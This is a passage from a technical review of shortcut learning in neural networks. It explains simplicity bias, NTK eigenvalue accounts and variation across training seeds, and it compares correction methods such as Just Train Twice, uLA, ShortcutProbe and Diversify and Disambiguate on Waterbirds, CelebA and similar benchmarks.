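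Simplicity bias also appeared when the simple feature was the less accurate one. The digit result could not show this, because one of the networks reached 95.4% when trained on the vehicles alone, which made the digit the more accurate cue in practice. In an artificial dataset, however, the simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while each of the complex features could give 100%. Small networks trained on all the features scored about 95% on held-out data and relied only on the simple one. When the researchers removed that feature, the same networks reached 100%. The bias had lowered held-out accuracy by five points, and searching over the usual training settings did not recover it.

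*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) found that longer training did not fix simplicity bias on MNIST-CIFAR. The paper suggests that once simple features are enough to classify the whole training set, a network effectively loses the others. A simple shared shortcut is enough when the training set contains no counterexamples to it.

It is less clear how far this extends to ordinary data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers had demonstrated extreme simplicity bias on partly artificial images because "feature" has no general, rigorous definition. The bias is also not always extreme. Sagawa and colleagues' network got 60% of the worst group in Waterbirds right, so it was not relying on the background alone. However, Waterbirds contains counterexamples to the background rule,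 so the network could fit the data better by also using the bird.

### Predictive and available cues

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the correct label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. The researchers generated data with two features and varied these properties independently, for example by making one feature's signal larger. They compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically best classifier, since some reliance is reasonable when the shortcut carries real information.

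When both features were 90% predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they did so even when that feature was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks. In an image version of the experiment, the colours of a circle and a square indicated the class, and the network relied too heavily on the larger shape, even when the smaller one was more predictive. This may be why networks use backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object.

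Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, give a mathematical account of why networks learn some features first. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a table with an entry for every pair of training examples. Each entry measures how much a small training step on one example changes the model's output on the other. For an extremely wide network, this table stays fixed during training, and the network's progress splits into separate patterns, each learned at its own speed:

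$$\langle v_i, Y-f\rangle = e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}\,\langle v_i, Y\rangle$$

Here v_i is a pattern of answers across the training set, Y is the labels, f is the model's current outputs, η is the learning rate and t is the training time. The left side is the error that remains along that pattern, and the pattern's eigenvalue, λ_i, sets how fast it shrinks. If one pattern's eigenvalue is ten times another's, by the time the slower pattern's error has halved, the faster one's has fallen to about a thousandth of its starting value.

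Lim and colleagues show that shortcuts tend to have large eigenvalues when the data form clusters. In Waterbirds, the matching images, such as waterbirds on water, form much larger groups than the counterexamples, and patterns that follow the larger clusters are learned faster. The imbalance also remains after training. For a simple linear network whose clusters have centres at right angles, the final weight on cluster k has the size

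$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\sum_i \pi_i\sigma_i^2+\pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2},$$

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, μ_k is its centre and σ_i² measures the scatter within cluster i. Suppose two large clusters each hold 47.5% of the data, two small ones each hold 2.5%, and every centre has length 1. With a scatter of 0.1, the weights are 0.83 for a large cluster and 0.20 for a small one. With a scatter of 0.001, they are 1.00 and 0.96, so the imbalance nearly disappears.

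This helps explain why the two papers appear to conflict. Hermann and colleagues found little or no shortcut bias in linear networks, but their theory assumed very little scatter within clusters. Lim and colleagues argue that real clusters are more spread out. The papers also measure different things. Hermann and colleagues count only reliance beyond that of the best classifier, while the weights above describe the best linear fit itself.

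The theory explains why a network gives little weight to a small cluster of counterexamples, but when the shortcut and the label are completely correlated, there are no counterexamples. Its proofs cover linear networks, and experiments tested whether more complex networks behave similarly. In those experiments, a pretrained ResNet-18 aligned more closely with the shortcut than with the true label on both Waterbirds and CelebA. The researchers had identified the shortcut by examining the network's test predictions, which again requires test data where the shortcut fails.

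### Larger and pretrained models

Neither scale nor pretraining has reliably removed the variation between runs. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, the larger, pretrained BiT models disagreed with one another less often than the ResNet-50 models did and varied less on pixelated images, but more on images with altered contrast. All 30 BiT models started from the same pretrained network, so the comparison leaves out any variation from pretraining. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT on paraphrase recognition. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger.

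*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) studied small language models whose training data fitted two grammar rules. To turn "the dog that can bark has eaten" into a question, the correct rule moves "has", while a shortcut moves the first auxiliary verb, "can". On new sentences where the rules gave different answers, a network that followed the correct rule would score 100% and one that followed the shortcut would score 0%. In one experiment, 90% of the training data favoured the correct rule, and networks with three layers mostly scored around 70%. Networks with six layers did better on average, and most scored 100%, but some random seeds produced networks that scored 0%.

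Fewer studies repeat all of pretraining, because it is expensive. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was mostly stable across runs, apart from two at the largest size whose loss had spiked during training. Agreement on individual answers was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, so on questions with four equally common answers, 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer about 62% of the time. Fine-tuning runs can also have similar accuracy but give different answers. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives an example of two runs with the same 60% accuracy but only 20% overlap in their predictions.

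Some evidence does suggest that scale helps repeated runs converge. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared models' next-word probabilities in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. Runs of larger models diverged during training and then converged again, while runs of smaller models never reconverged. Predictions converged more reliably for common words than for rare ones.

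Results from 2026 are also mostly stable across seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used three seeds to measure the effect of an extra training stage on a model with 3 billion parameters. The effect went in the same direction for every category of practical task in all three seeds. On a grammar test, however, it ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, and models without the extra stage differed by 1.6 points. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) found little variation across three seeds on most of its grammar tests, but more on those where accuracy was low.

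These models are small by the standards of 2026, and only the grammar-rule experiment was designed to test reliance on a shortcut. If larger models do agree more across seeds, they may have converged on either the intended rule or the same shortcut, and comparing seeds will be less useful for telling which.

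## Upweighting a model's errors without group labels

Because networks tend to learn simple cues first, a network trained only briefly has often learned the shortcut and little else. Its mistakes on the training data should include many of the examples where the shortcut fails. Several methods use those mistakes in place of group labels. They train one model, then train a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong.

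### Just Train Twice

The simplest of these methods is Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues published in 2021. It has two stages:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but only for a limited time T. Collect every training example that it misclassifies. These examples are the error set, E.
2. Train a new network on the whole training set, counting each example in the error set λ times and every other example once.

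The second network therefore minimises

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{i} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta), \qquad w_i = \lambda \text{ if example } i \text{ is in } E \text{, otherwise } 1,$$

where θ stands for the network's parameters and ℓ_i is the loss on training example i. With λ = 1, this is ordinary training.

The time limit matters because a large network that trains for long enough will fit every training example, including the counterexamples, and leave the error set empty. If it stops too soon, its errors are less informative. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when the first network trained for 40 to 60 passes through the data, and dropped outside that range. Liu and colleagues used 60 passes with λ = 100 for Waterbirds and one pass with λ = 50 for CelebA.

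They then used the group labels, which JTT had not seen during training, to check what the Waterbirds error set contained. Their percentages imply a set of about 257 images:

| Group | Training images | In the error set (approximate) | Share of the error set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 19% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 69 | 27% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 53% |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 1% |

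Ordinary training did worst on waterbirds on land, which made up 1.2% of the training data. The error set contained 87.5% of these examples, and they made up 19.1% of the set. With λ = 100, they account for about 16% of the examples the second network is trained on.

More than half of the error set, however, consists of waterbirds on water, where the background gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that these images are there because waterbirds are the rarer class, at 23% of the training data. Removing them from the error set lowered JTT's worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so JTT was partly correcting a class imbalance, which is a separate problem from the shortcut. The choice of individual images mattered much less, since replacing each image in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points.

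### Learning from Failure, EIIL and GEORGE

Learning from Failure (LfF), a method from 2020, trains its two networks side by side and deliberately makes the first one worse. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the first network minimises a generalised cross-entropy loss,

$$\ell_{\text{GCE}} = \frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q},$$

where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. The usual cross-entropy loss, −log p, pushes hardest on examples that the network gets wrong. The generalised version multiplies that push by p^q. At q = 0.5, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 95% of its usual influence on training, while one with p = 0.1 keeps only 32%. The network concentrates on examples it already finds easy, which should deepen its reliance on the shortcut.

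The second network uses the usual loss, but with a weight on each example:

$$W = \frac{\log p_B}{\log p_B + \log p_D}.$$

Here p_B is the probability that the first, biased network gives to the correct label, and p_D is the second network's probability. A waterbird on land with p_B = 0.1 and p_D = 0.5 gets a weight of 0.77. A waterbird on water with p_B = 0.95 and p_D = 0.8 gets 0.19, so the waterbird on land, the counterexample to the shortcut, counts about four times as much.

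These weights change throughout training, whereas JTT fixes its error set once. Liu and colleagues found that fixing the set, or at least updating it rarely, helped. In a version of JTT that recalculated the error set from the second network's mistakes, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.6% with updates every 50 passes and 77.1% with updates every 10.

Two related methods use the first model to infer groups instead of weighting individual mistakes. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) briefly describes both. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) searches for the split of the training data that makes the link between features and label differ most between the two parts. On Waterbirds, a good split would separate the images whose background matches the bird from those where it doesn't. Another method then trains a model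 to do well on both parts. GEORGE clusters the first model's internal representations of the images, treats the clusters as hidden subclasses, and trains a model to do well on each. Unlike GEORGE, EIIL still uses group labels for validation.

Liu and colleagues compared JTT with LfF, ordinary training and group DRO, which uses group labels for every training example. They used the familiar datasets and CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which mentions of particular demographic groups correlate with toxicity. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

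| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| LfF | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. But average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 93.3% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA. The CivilComments result is weaker evidence about shortcuts, because just balancing the toxic and non-toxic comments worked about as well as group DRO there.

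### Choosing the settings

JTT trains without group labels, but someone still has to choose T, λ, the learning rate and the strength of regularisation (a penalty that discourages the network from fitting its training data too closely). Liu and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. They also tried choosing by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels, and the worst-group accuracy on the test set collapsed:

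| Dataset and method | Settings chosen by worst-group accuracy | Settings chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% |
| Waterbirds, LfF | 78.0% | 44.1% |
| CelebA, JTT | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| CelebA, LfF | 77.2% | 24.4% |

Choosing hyperparameters by average accuracy typically led to weaker regularisation and longer training. Both make it easier for a network to memorise the few counterexamples while still using the shortcut for everything else.

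JTT without group labels scored 62.5%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training, but Liu and colleagues used group labels to tune the ordinary network, including to decide when to stop training it. They do not report what ordinary training scores when its settings are chosen by average accuracy, so their results do not show which method is better for a developer with no group labels.

JTT's apparent advantage when labels are available also depends on the choice of baseline. Tsirigotis and colleagues list another result for ordinary training tuned with validation group labels, which reached 86.7% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA. That equals JTT's score on Waterbirds and is 3.3 points below it on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues' ordinary network, by contrast, scored 60.0% on Waterbirds. Some of the improvement attributed to upweighting may therefore come from careful tuning.

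The validation set can be small. JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds when the researchers cut the validation set to 119 images, though it dropped to 76.0% when they halved it again. However, half of the images in the full Waterbirds validation set are counterexamples. A validation set drawn at random from the training source would have far fewer, and under complete correlation it would have none. Every image would then belong to a group where the shortcut works, so worst-group accuracy would reward the shortcut just as average accuracy does.

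### When the validation data carry the same correlation

Delzer and Bender tested correction methods on validation data that share most of the training data's bias. They built small image datasets with 800 training images and 200 validation images, and in the main version the cue matched the class in 98% of both. Each of the two kinds of counterexample had eight training images and two validation images. The tasks and cues were:

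- Squares: tell whether a small square is dark or bright, with the brightness of the background as the cue.
- Smiling: tell whether a person is smiling, with the opacity of a watermark as the cue.
- Blond: recognise blond hair, with gender as the cue.
- Tissue: find breast cancer that has spread, with a colour cast that depends on the hospital as the cue.

A fifth dataset, Follicles, has a natural imbalance instead of a constructed one. The task is to judge an ovarian follicle's growth stage, and the cue is the follicle's size.

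The ordinary models scored very well in validation. On the tissue images, the one with the best validation accuracy scored 99.0% in validation but 55.3% on a test set with equal numbers of images from each of the four groups.

Delzer and Bender then applied five corrections to the ordinary models. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, using equal numbers of images from each group. Group DRO, in this study, continued training the whole network with more weight on the group where it performed worst. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC both estimate the direction inside the network that corresponds to the cue. P-ClArC removes that direction, while RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to it. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits images until the model changes its answer, asks a teacher for the correct label of each edited image, and retrains the model on the edited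 images whose correct label didn't change.

The table gives the average of the accuracies on the four groups. All the methods except CFKD had the true group labels.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
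| Tissue | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD did best on four of these five datasets, but it had information the other methods lacked from its teacher, a model trained on balanced data that stood in for a human expert. CFKD is also the only one of the five methods that can work with no counterexamples in the data, because it makes its own. DFR had only eight images per group to retrain on, except on Follicles, where it had 93 and came second.

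The researchers chose settings for the other four methods by average group accuracy on the validation set, a very noisy measure. With two images in a group, getting one more right raises the average over four groups by 12.5 percentage points. A model that guesses at random on the four validation counterexamples has a one in 16 chance of getting them all right, so about six in 100 such models would look perfect on them.

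The noise affected which models Delzer and Bender chose. In a version of the hair task where only blond men were rare, P-ClArC worked best on the test set when applied at the network's sixth layer, but on the validation images it worked best at the first. On the smiling task, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 4.8% with the true group labels, lower than the uncorrected model's 7.3%. With labels from an error-prone automatic method that clusters attribution maps, it reached 40.8%. Delzer and Bender think the tiny validation groups are the most likely reason for these fluctuations. They found that methods with many settings to search were more vulnerable to the noise, since each additional setting is another chance to fit the validation images by luck.

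They did not test JTT. But JTT has at least two settings that ordinary training lacks, and Liu and colleagues' results show how much its performance depends on them.

### An error set without counterexamples

Even perfect tuning would not help if the training data contained no counterexamples. A formula in Garg and colleagues' 2026 paper gives the share of counterexamples in an error set when there are two classes and two cue values. Let ρ be the share of training examples in which the cue matches the label, and suppose the first model follows the cue except in a fraction ε of cases. It makes a mistake on a matching example when it departs from the cue, and on a counterexample when it follows the cue. The share of counterexamples among its errors is therefore

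$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho+(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

With ε = 2% and 10,000 training examples, the expected error sets are:

| Cue matches label (ρ) | Counterexamples in the error set | Other examples in the error set | Share that are counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 490 | 190 | 72% |
| 99% | 98 | 198 | 33% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 200 | 5% |
| 100% | 0 | 200 | 0% |

The share in the Waterbirds error set was about 46%, lower than the first row predicts, mostly because the set included so many waterbirds on water. The formula assumes the first model departs from the cue equally often in both classes.

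The last row shows complete correlation. Removing the counterexamples from Waterbirds, for example, leaves 4,555 images. If the first network misreads a murky background in 45 of them and another 20 have the wrong label, the error set contains 65 images. With λ = 100, these make up 59% of the second network's training data.

A mislabelled waterbird on water contradicts both the bird rule and the background rule, so the network can fit it only by memorising it. The second network could get the murky photographs right by using the bird or by classifying backgrounds more accurately. The loss is the same either way, but only using the bird would reduce its reliance on the background. If the first network makes no mistakes, the error set is empty and JTT is ordinary training. JTT performs at chance level on MNIST-CIFAR images under complete correlation.

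The robot-arm photographs of Tsirigotis and colleagues are a less extreme case, because only some combinations of shape and colour are missing from training. The objects come in six shapes and six colours. In training, each shape appears in only two, three, four or five colours, while the test set contains all 36 combinations in equal proportion. The validation set has the same gaps as the training set, so group labels cannot help anyone tune a method for the missing combinations.

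| Colours seen per shape | Combinations seen in training | Ordinary training | Group DRO | JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 31.9% | 31.2% | 31.9% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 47.7% | 46.0% | 48.9% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 71.9% | 69.7% | 67.8% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 83.1% | 82.2% | 83.3% |

The accuracies are close to the share of combinations seen in training, which is roughly what a model would score if it got every familiar combination right and every new one wrong. Group DRO used a group label for every training image but did no better than ordinary training, because there were no images from the missing groups to upweight. Logit correction, another method that trains a second network alongside a biased one, reached 94.6% with five colours per shape, but with fewer colours it did worse than ordinary training.

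Tsirigotis and colleagues did not test complete correlation, where each shape has its own single colour and a network could classify every training image by colour alone. Even with two colours per shape, each colour also appears on two shapes, so a network has to learn something about shape to get more than half of the training images right.

### A proxy for the missing labels

Tsirigotis and colleagues also proposed unsupervised logit adjustment (uLA), a way to train and tune a model without group labels. They first use self-supervised learning to train a network on images without their labels, for example by teaching it to match two altered copies of the same picture. They then add a simple classifier on top of this network and train it to predict the label. Because the classifier is so limited, they expect it to rely on the shortcut cue, and they use its predictions as a proxy for that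 cue.

The proxy's first use is in validation. The method sorts the validation examples by their true label y and the proxy's answer b, then averages a model's accuracy over the resulting cells:

$$\text{score}(f) = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y,\,b}\text{accuracy of } f \text{ on } S_{y,b},$$

where K is the number of classes and S_{y,b} is the set of examples in one cell. On Waterbirds, the waterbirds that the proxy calls landbirds should mostly be waterbirds on land. For tasks with few classes, the researchers use the lowest accuracy in any cell instead of the average.

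The proxy also changes how the final network learns. During training, the method adds a term to the network's score for each class:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x) \propto \exp\big(h_\theta(x)_y + \eta \log \hat p(y\mid b)\big).$$

Here h_θ(x)_y is the network's own score for class y, η sets the strength of the adjustment, and p̂(y | b) is the estimated share of class y among examples the proxy classifies as b. If 95% of the images the proxy classifies as waterbirds are waterbirds, then with η = 1 the method adds −0.05 to the waterbird score of each of those images and −3.0 to the landbird score. The added terms account for most of the labels, so the network learns mainly from the examples the proxy gets wrong. When the model is in use, the method drops the added terms.

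This worked well where counterexamples were rare. uLA's worst-group accuracy was 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA, close to or better than JTT with validation group labels. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which a type of image noise matched the class in 99% of training images, uLA's average group accuracy was 62.5%, compared with 25.8% for ordinary training and 38.3% for group DRO. Tsirigotis and colleagues list the 72.6% for ordinary training on Waterbirds as a result without group labels, but Liu and colleagues used validation group labels to get it, so a baseline without them might well have been lower.

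The validation score still needs counterexamples. If the proxy classifies every validation image correctly, the only non-empty cells are those where its prediction matches the label, and the score becomes accuracy averaged over classes. Tsirigotis and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when they trained the proxy entirely with labels, which allowed it to fit the training set too well. The correlation between the validation score and test accuracy was 0.69, compared with 0.82 for the self-supervised proxy.

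The training method has the same weakness. When the background and the label are perfectly correlated, a proxy that relies on the background classifies every training image correctly. The added terms then predict almost every label by themselves, so the final network has almost nothing left to learn.

uLA did much better than the other methods on the missing combinations of shape and colour, with 59.6% accuracy when each shape had two colours and 80.5% when it had three. But the researchers' own comparisons suggest that the proxy was not the reason. It had failed to identify colour well, and they attribute the improvement to the self-supervised training.

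That training may have brought in an assumption about the task. Its alterations to the pictures included random colour changes and conversion to grey, which encourage a network to treat differently coloured copies of an image as the same. The network still retained colour information, since a simple classifier could read colour from its representations 99.9% of the time on familiar combinations and 87.2% on the balanced test set. But the alterations favour shape over colour, and a developer facing an unknown shortcut would not know which alterations to choose.

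### ShortcutProbe and blurred images

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, look for the shortcut inside a trained model. They collect images from different classes to which the model gives the same answer, such as waterbirds and landbirds that it calls waterbirds. Whatever these images have in common inside the network is a candidate for the shortcut. The method learns a small set of directions that is enough to reproduce the shared answer, then retrains the last layer by minimising

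$$\frac{\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ori}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{spu}}}.$$

The numerator contains the loss on the images themselves, and the denominator is the loss when the last layer receives only the part of each image's representation that lies along the suspected directions. The ratio gets smaller as the model classifies the images better and as the suspected directions become less useful to it. Here λ balances these two aims and is unrelated to JTT's weight.

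Zheng and colleagues chose settings without group labels, using accuracy on the worst class. ShortcutProbe reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.8% on Waterbirds and 83.4% on CelebA, compared with 80.3% and 45.6% for ordinary training.

On Waterbirds, most of this gain seems to come from the retraining data, which was half of a validation set that is balanced between backgrounds. Retraining only the last layer on the same images, with class labels only, gave 90.3%. When the researchers took the images from the training set instead, ShortcutProbe barely improved on ordinary training, because the model already classified most of them correctly. The CelebA result is better evidence for the method, since simple last-layer retraining reached only 72.2% there. The comparison with JTT is harder to interpret, because the 86.7% listed for JTT on Waterbirds matches what Liu and colleagues reported for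 tuning with group labels, while the 40.6% on CelebA matches what they reported for tuning without them.

ShortcutProbe needs images that the model misclassifies because of the shortcut. If the model makes no mistakes, ShortcutProbe can still run by treating the half of each class with the highest loss as misclassified. But when the correlation is complete, no landbird has water behind it, so the two classes share no background that could reveal the shortcut, and a high loss would indicate only that an image was hard to classify.

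Methods based on early mistakes also require choosing when in training to record them. Kumar's short report *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) avoids that choice by examining a model that has finished training. By then the model classifies nearly all its training images correctly, but Kumar argues that it has memorised the counterexamples individually and that its answers on them are therefore fragile. The test blurs every training image by a fixed amount and flags those whose predicted class changes.

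On Waterbirds, the blur changed the model's answer for 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but for only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Kumar then split each class into flagged and unflagged images and retrained the model, sampling all four sets equally often. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the sets came from true group labels.

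This is a large improvement for a method that needs only two predictions per training image, but the evidence comes from only one dataset and one random seed. Kumar also did not vary the amount of blur or compare the method with others under the same conditions. The blur may also suit this shortcut. It removes fine detail and keeps broad shapes and colours, so it obscures the bird but leaves a watery background recognisable. If the shortcut were a fine detail, such as a thin ruler mark beside a skin lesion, blurring might change the model's answers on the images that follow the shortcut.

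The method also needs the data to contain counterexamples. Of the 462 images it flagged, 169 were counterexamples. If the data had none and the method flagged the other images at the same rates, it would still flag about 293 images, roughly 256 landbirds on land and 37 waterbirds on water. Retraining would then draw a quarter of its examples from those 37 waterbirds.

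## Training models to disagree

When the training data contain no counterexamples to the shortcut, reweighting the data cannot teach a network which feature the task depends on. Another approach is to train several models that each fit the labelled data using a different rule. A person then examines the models, or the inputs on which they give different answers, and decides which model uses the intended feature. That decision requires information from outside the training set, but sometimes a single label is enough.

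### Successive models with different gradients

An early version of this idea comes from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. It uses a model's input gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. For an image, large values mark the pixels that most affect the prediction. Ross and colleagues train a first model in the ordinary way and record where its gradients are largest. They then train a second model with a penalty on large gradients in the same places. Apart from a standard penalty on large parameters, its loss is

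$$\sum_{n}\ell_n(\theta) + \lambda\sum_{n,d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat y_{nk}\right)^2.$$

Here ℓ_n is the usual loss on example n, x_nd is one part of its input, ŷ_nk is the predicted probability of class k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A_nd is 1 where an earlier model had a large gradient and 0 elsewhere. Each new model has to avoid the parts of the input that any earlier model relied on. The process stops when accuracy drops or the gradients stop changing, and an expert then inspects the models.

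One test of this method used images of five by five pixels, in two classes that could be told apart by either of two rules. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the middle three pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. With ordinary training, the model learned the corner rule every time. The second model learned the top-row rule, and the third did no better than guessing because there was no other rule to learn.

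They also made a set of handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. The patch's shade depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 55% on the test, compared with 96% for the same network on digits without patches. The second model in the sequence recovered that accuracy, but by the end some models had gone back to using the patch.

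Ross and colleagues warn that validation accuracy is a poor guide for choosing the penalty strength, λ, when the validation data also contain the misleading cue. They recommend raising λ until the two parts of the loss are about the same size.

This method needs no extra data, but it works best when the competing features are in different parts of the input, like a bird and its background, rather than in the same pixels, like a digit's colour and shape. A later paper, *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, defines diversity by how differently models extrapolate beyond the training data. Other methods directly compare models' predictions on new inputs.

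### Heads that share a network

Lee and colleagues' method, Diversify and Disambiguate (DivDis), adds unlabelled data from the setting where the model will be used. A single network processes each input, and several small classifiers, called heads, make separate predictions from its output. Most of the experiments used two heads. Lee and colleagues train the whole system to minimise

$$\sum_{i} C(h_i) + \alpha \sum_{i<j} I(h_i,h_j) + \beta \sum_{i} R(h_i),$$

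where h_i is head i, and α and β set the balance between the terms. The first term is the usual loss on the labelled data, so every head has to fit them. The second is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled data, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

$$I(h_i,h_j) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p_i(a)\,p_j(b)}.$$

Here p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled inputs for which head i outputs a and head j outputs b, while p_i(a) and p_j(b) are the shares for each head alone.

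In the example of cows on grass and camels on sand, suppose the developer also has 100 unlabelled photographs, 25 of each combination of animal and ground. A head that uses the animal and a head that uses the ground agree on the 50 photographs with familiar combinations and disagree on the other 50. When one predicts "cow", the other is equally likely to predict either animal, so their mutual information is zero. Two heads that both use the ground always agree, so their mutual information is log 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for two equally common answers. Minimising mutual information therefore favours the pair that uses different features.

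DivDis trains the heads to give independent answers rather than opposite ones. If the heads were rewarded for disagreeing as often as possible, one could learn the ground rule and reverse its answers on the unlabelled photographs. The two heads would then disagree on all 100 photographs while using the same feature. Their mutual information would still be 0.69, because each head's answer would determine the other's.

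The third term keeps each head's mix of predicted classes close to an expected mix, usually the one in the labelled data. Without it, a head could fit the labelled photographs and label every other photograph a cow. The second term would not prevent this, because a constant prediction has zero mutual information with anything.

### Choosing a head with one label

After training, someone has to choose a head. DivDis ranks the unlabelled inputs by how much the heads' predictions differ, and a person labels the top few. This is called active querying. In the cow and camel example, the top input might be a cow standing on sand. The person labels it "cow", which matches the animal head's prediction and not the ground head's, so the animal head is the one to choose.

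Labelling photographs at random is less efficient, since half of them show familiar combinations on which the heads agree. Five random labels would leave about a 3% chance that none of them was informative. Lee and colleagues also prove a more general guarantee for random labels. If the best of N heads has an error rate at least Δ below that of any other, then

$$m = \frac{2(\log 2N - \log \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

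labels are enough to select it with probability at least 1 − δ. For two heads with error rates of 0% and 50%, being 95% sure takes 36 labels by this formula, which is cautious because it has to cover heads that make scattered mistakes. On MNIST-CIFAR, the images that pair a digit with a vehicle, one active label was enough to find the better head, while random labelling worked with 32. For most other tasks, the researchers used 16 active labels.

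### Results under complete correlation

To test DivDis, Lee and colleagues removed the counterexamples to the shortcut from the training sets of Waterbirds, MultiNLI and CelebA. The CelebA tasks used four new pairs of facial attributes, with one attribute in each pair as the label and the other as the shortcut. The unlabelled data came from the original validation sets, which still contained counterexamples. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Random guessing would score 33.3% on MultiNLI and 50% on the other tasks.

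| Task and shortcut | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: background | 7.0% | 47.1% | 82.4% |
| MultiNLI: negation words | 22.8% | 39.8% | 71.5% |
| CelebA, open mouth: lipstick | 57.0% | 59.3% | 85.6% |
| CelebA, attractive: smiling | 41.1% | 61.3% | 68.5% |
| CelebA, wavy hair: high cheekbones | 71.9% | 83.7% | 67.1% |
| CelebA, heavy makeup: big lips | 23.0% | 21.7% | 73.5% |

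JTT scored 26.5% on Waterbirds and 40.5% on MultiNLI. On MNIST-CIFAR, ordinary training, JTT and group DRO all scored near 50%, while DivDis scored above 75%.

Training several models independently helped much less than training them to disagree. On the modified Waterbirds, an ensemble of two such independent models reached a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%. Using labelled examples to choose the better of the two raised this only to 36.0%, so most of DivDis's advantage came from the disagreement training. This fits the earlier evidence that separate training runs often learn the same shortcut.

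With four labelled target examples, DivDis did better on the modified Waterbirds and CelebA than two alternatives did with 128. One alternative added the labelled examples to ordinary training, and the other used them to retrain only the last layer. Neither used the unlabelled images, which gave DivDis extra information about the new setting.

The CelebA results are less consistent. On the wavy-hair task, DivDis did worse than ordinary training and more than 16 points worse than group DRO. On the original CelebA task, where the training data do contain counterexamples, DivDis scored 55.0%, well below JTT tuned with group labels but above JTT tuned by average accuracy. DivDis scored the same under both ways of tuning, which helps developers who lack group labels, although the score is low.

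The intended feature may also be too hard for any head to learn. Lee and colleagues tested this with collages of four small images, all of which indicated the same label during training. With four heads, the highest accuracy any head reached was 96.5% on handwritten digits, 73.0% on house numbers, 69.2% on clothing and 52.7% on cars and trucks. If the vehicle were the intended feature, no head would do much better than guessing.

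DivDis slightly improved the detection of collapsed lungs on the chest X-rays. For patients without a chest drain, the AUC rose from 0.717 with ordinary training to 0.737 with DivDis, and for those with a drain it was almost unchanged. However, Lee and colleagues had selected the unlabelled images so that half showed drains, which a hospital could not have done unless it had already noticed the drains.

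### D-BAT and the mix of unlabelled data

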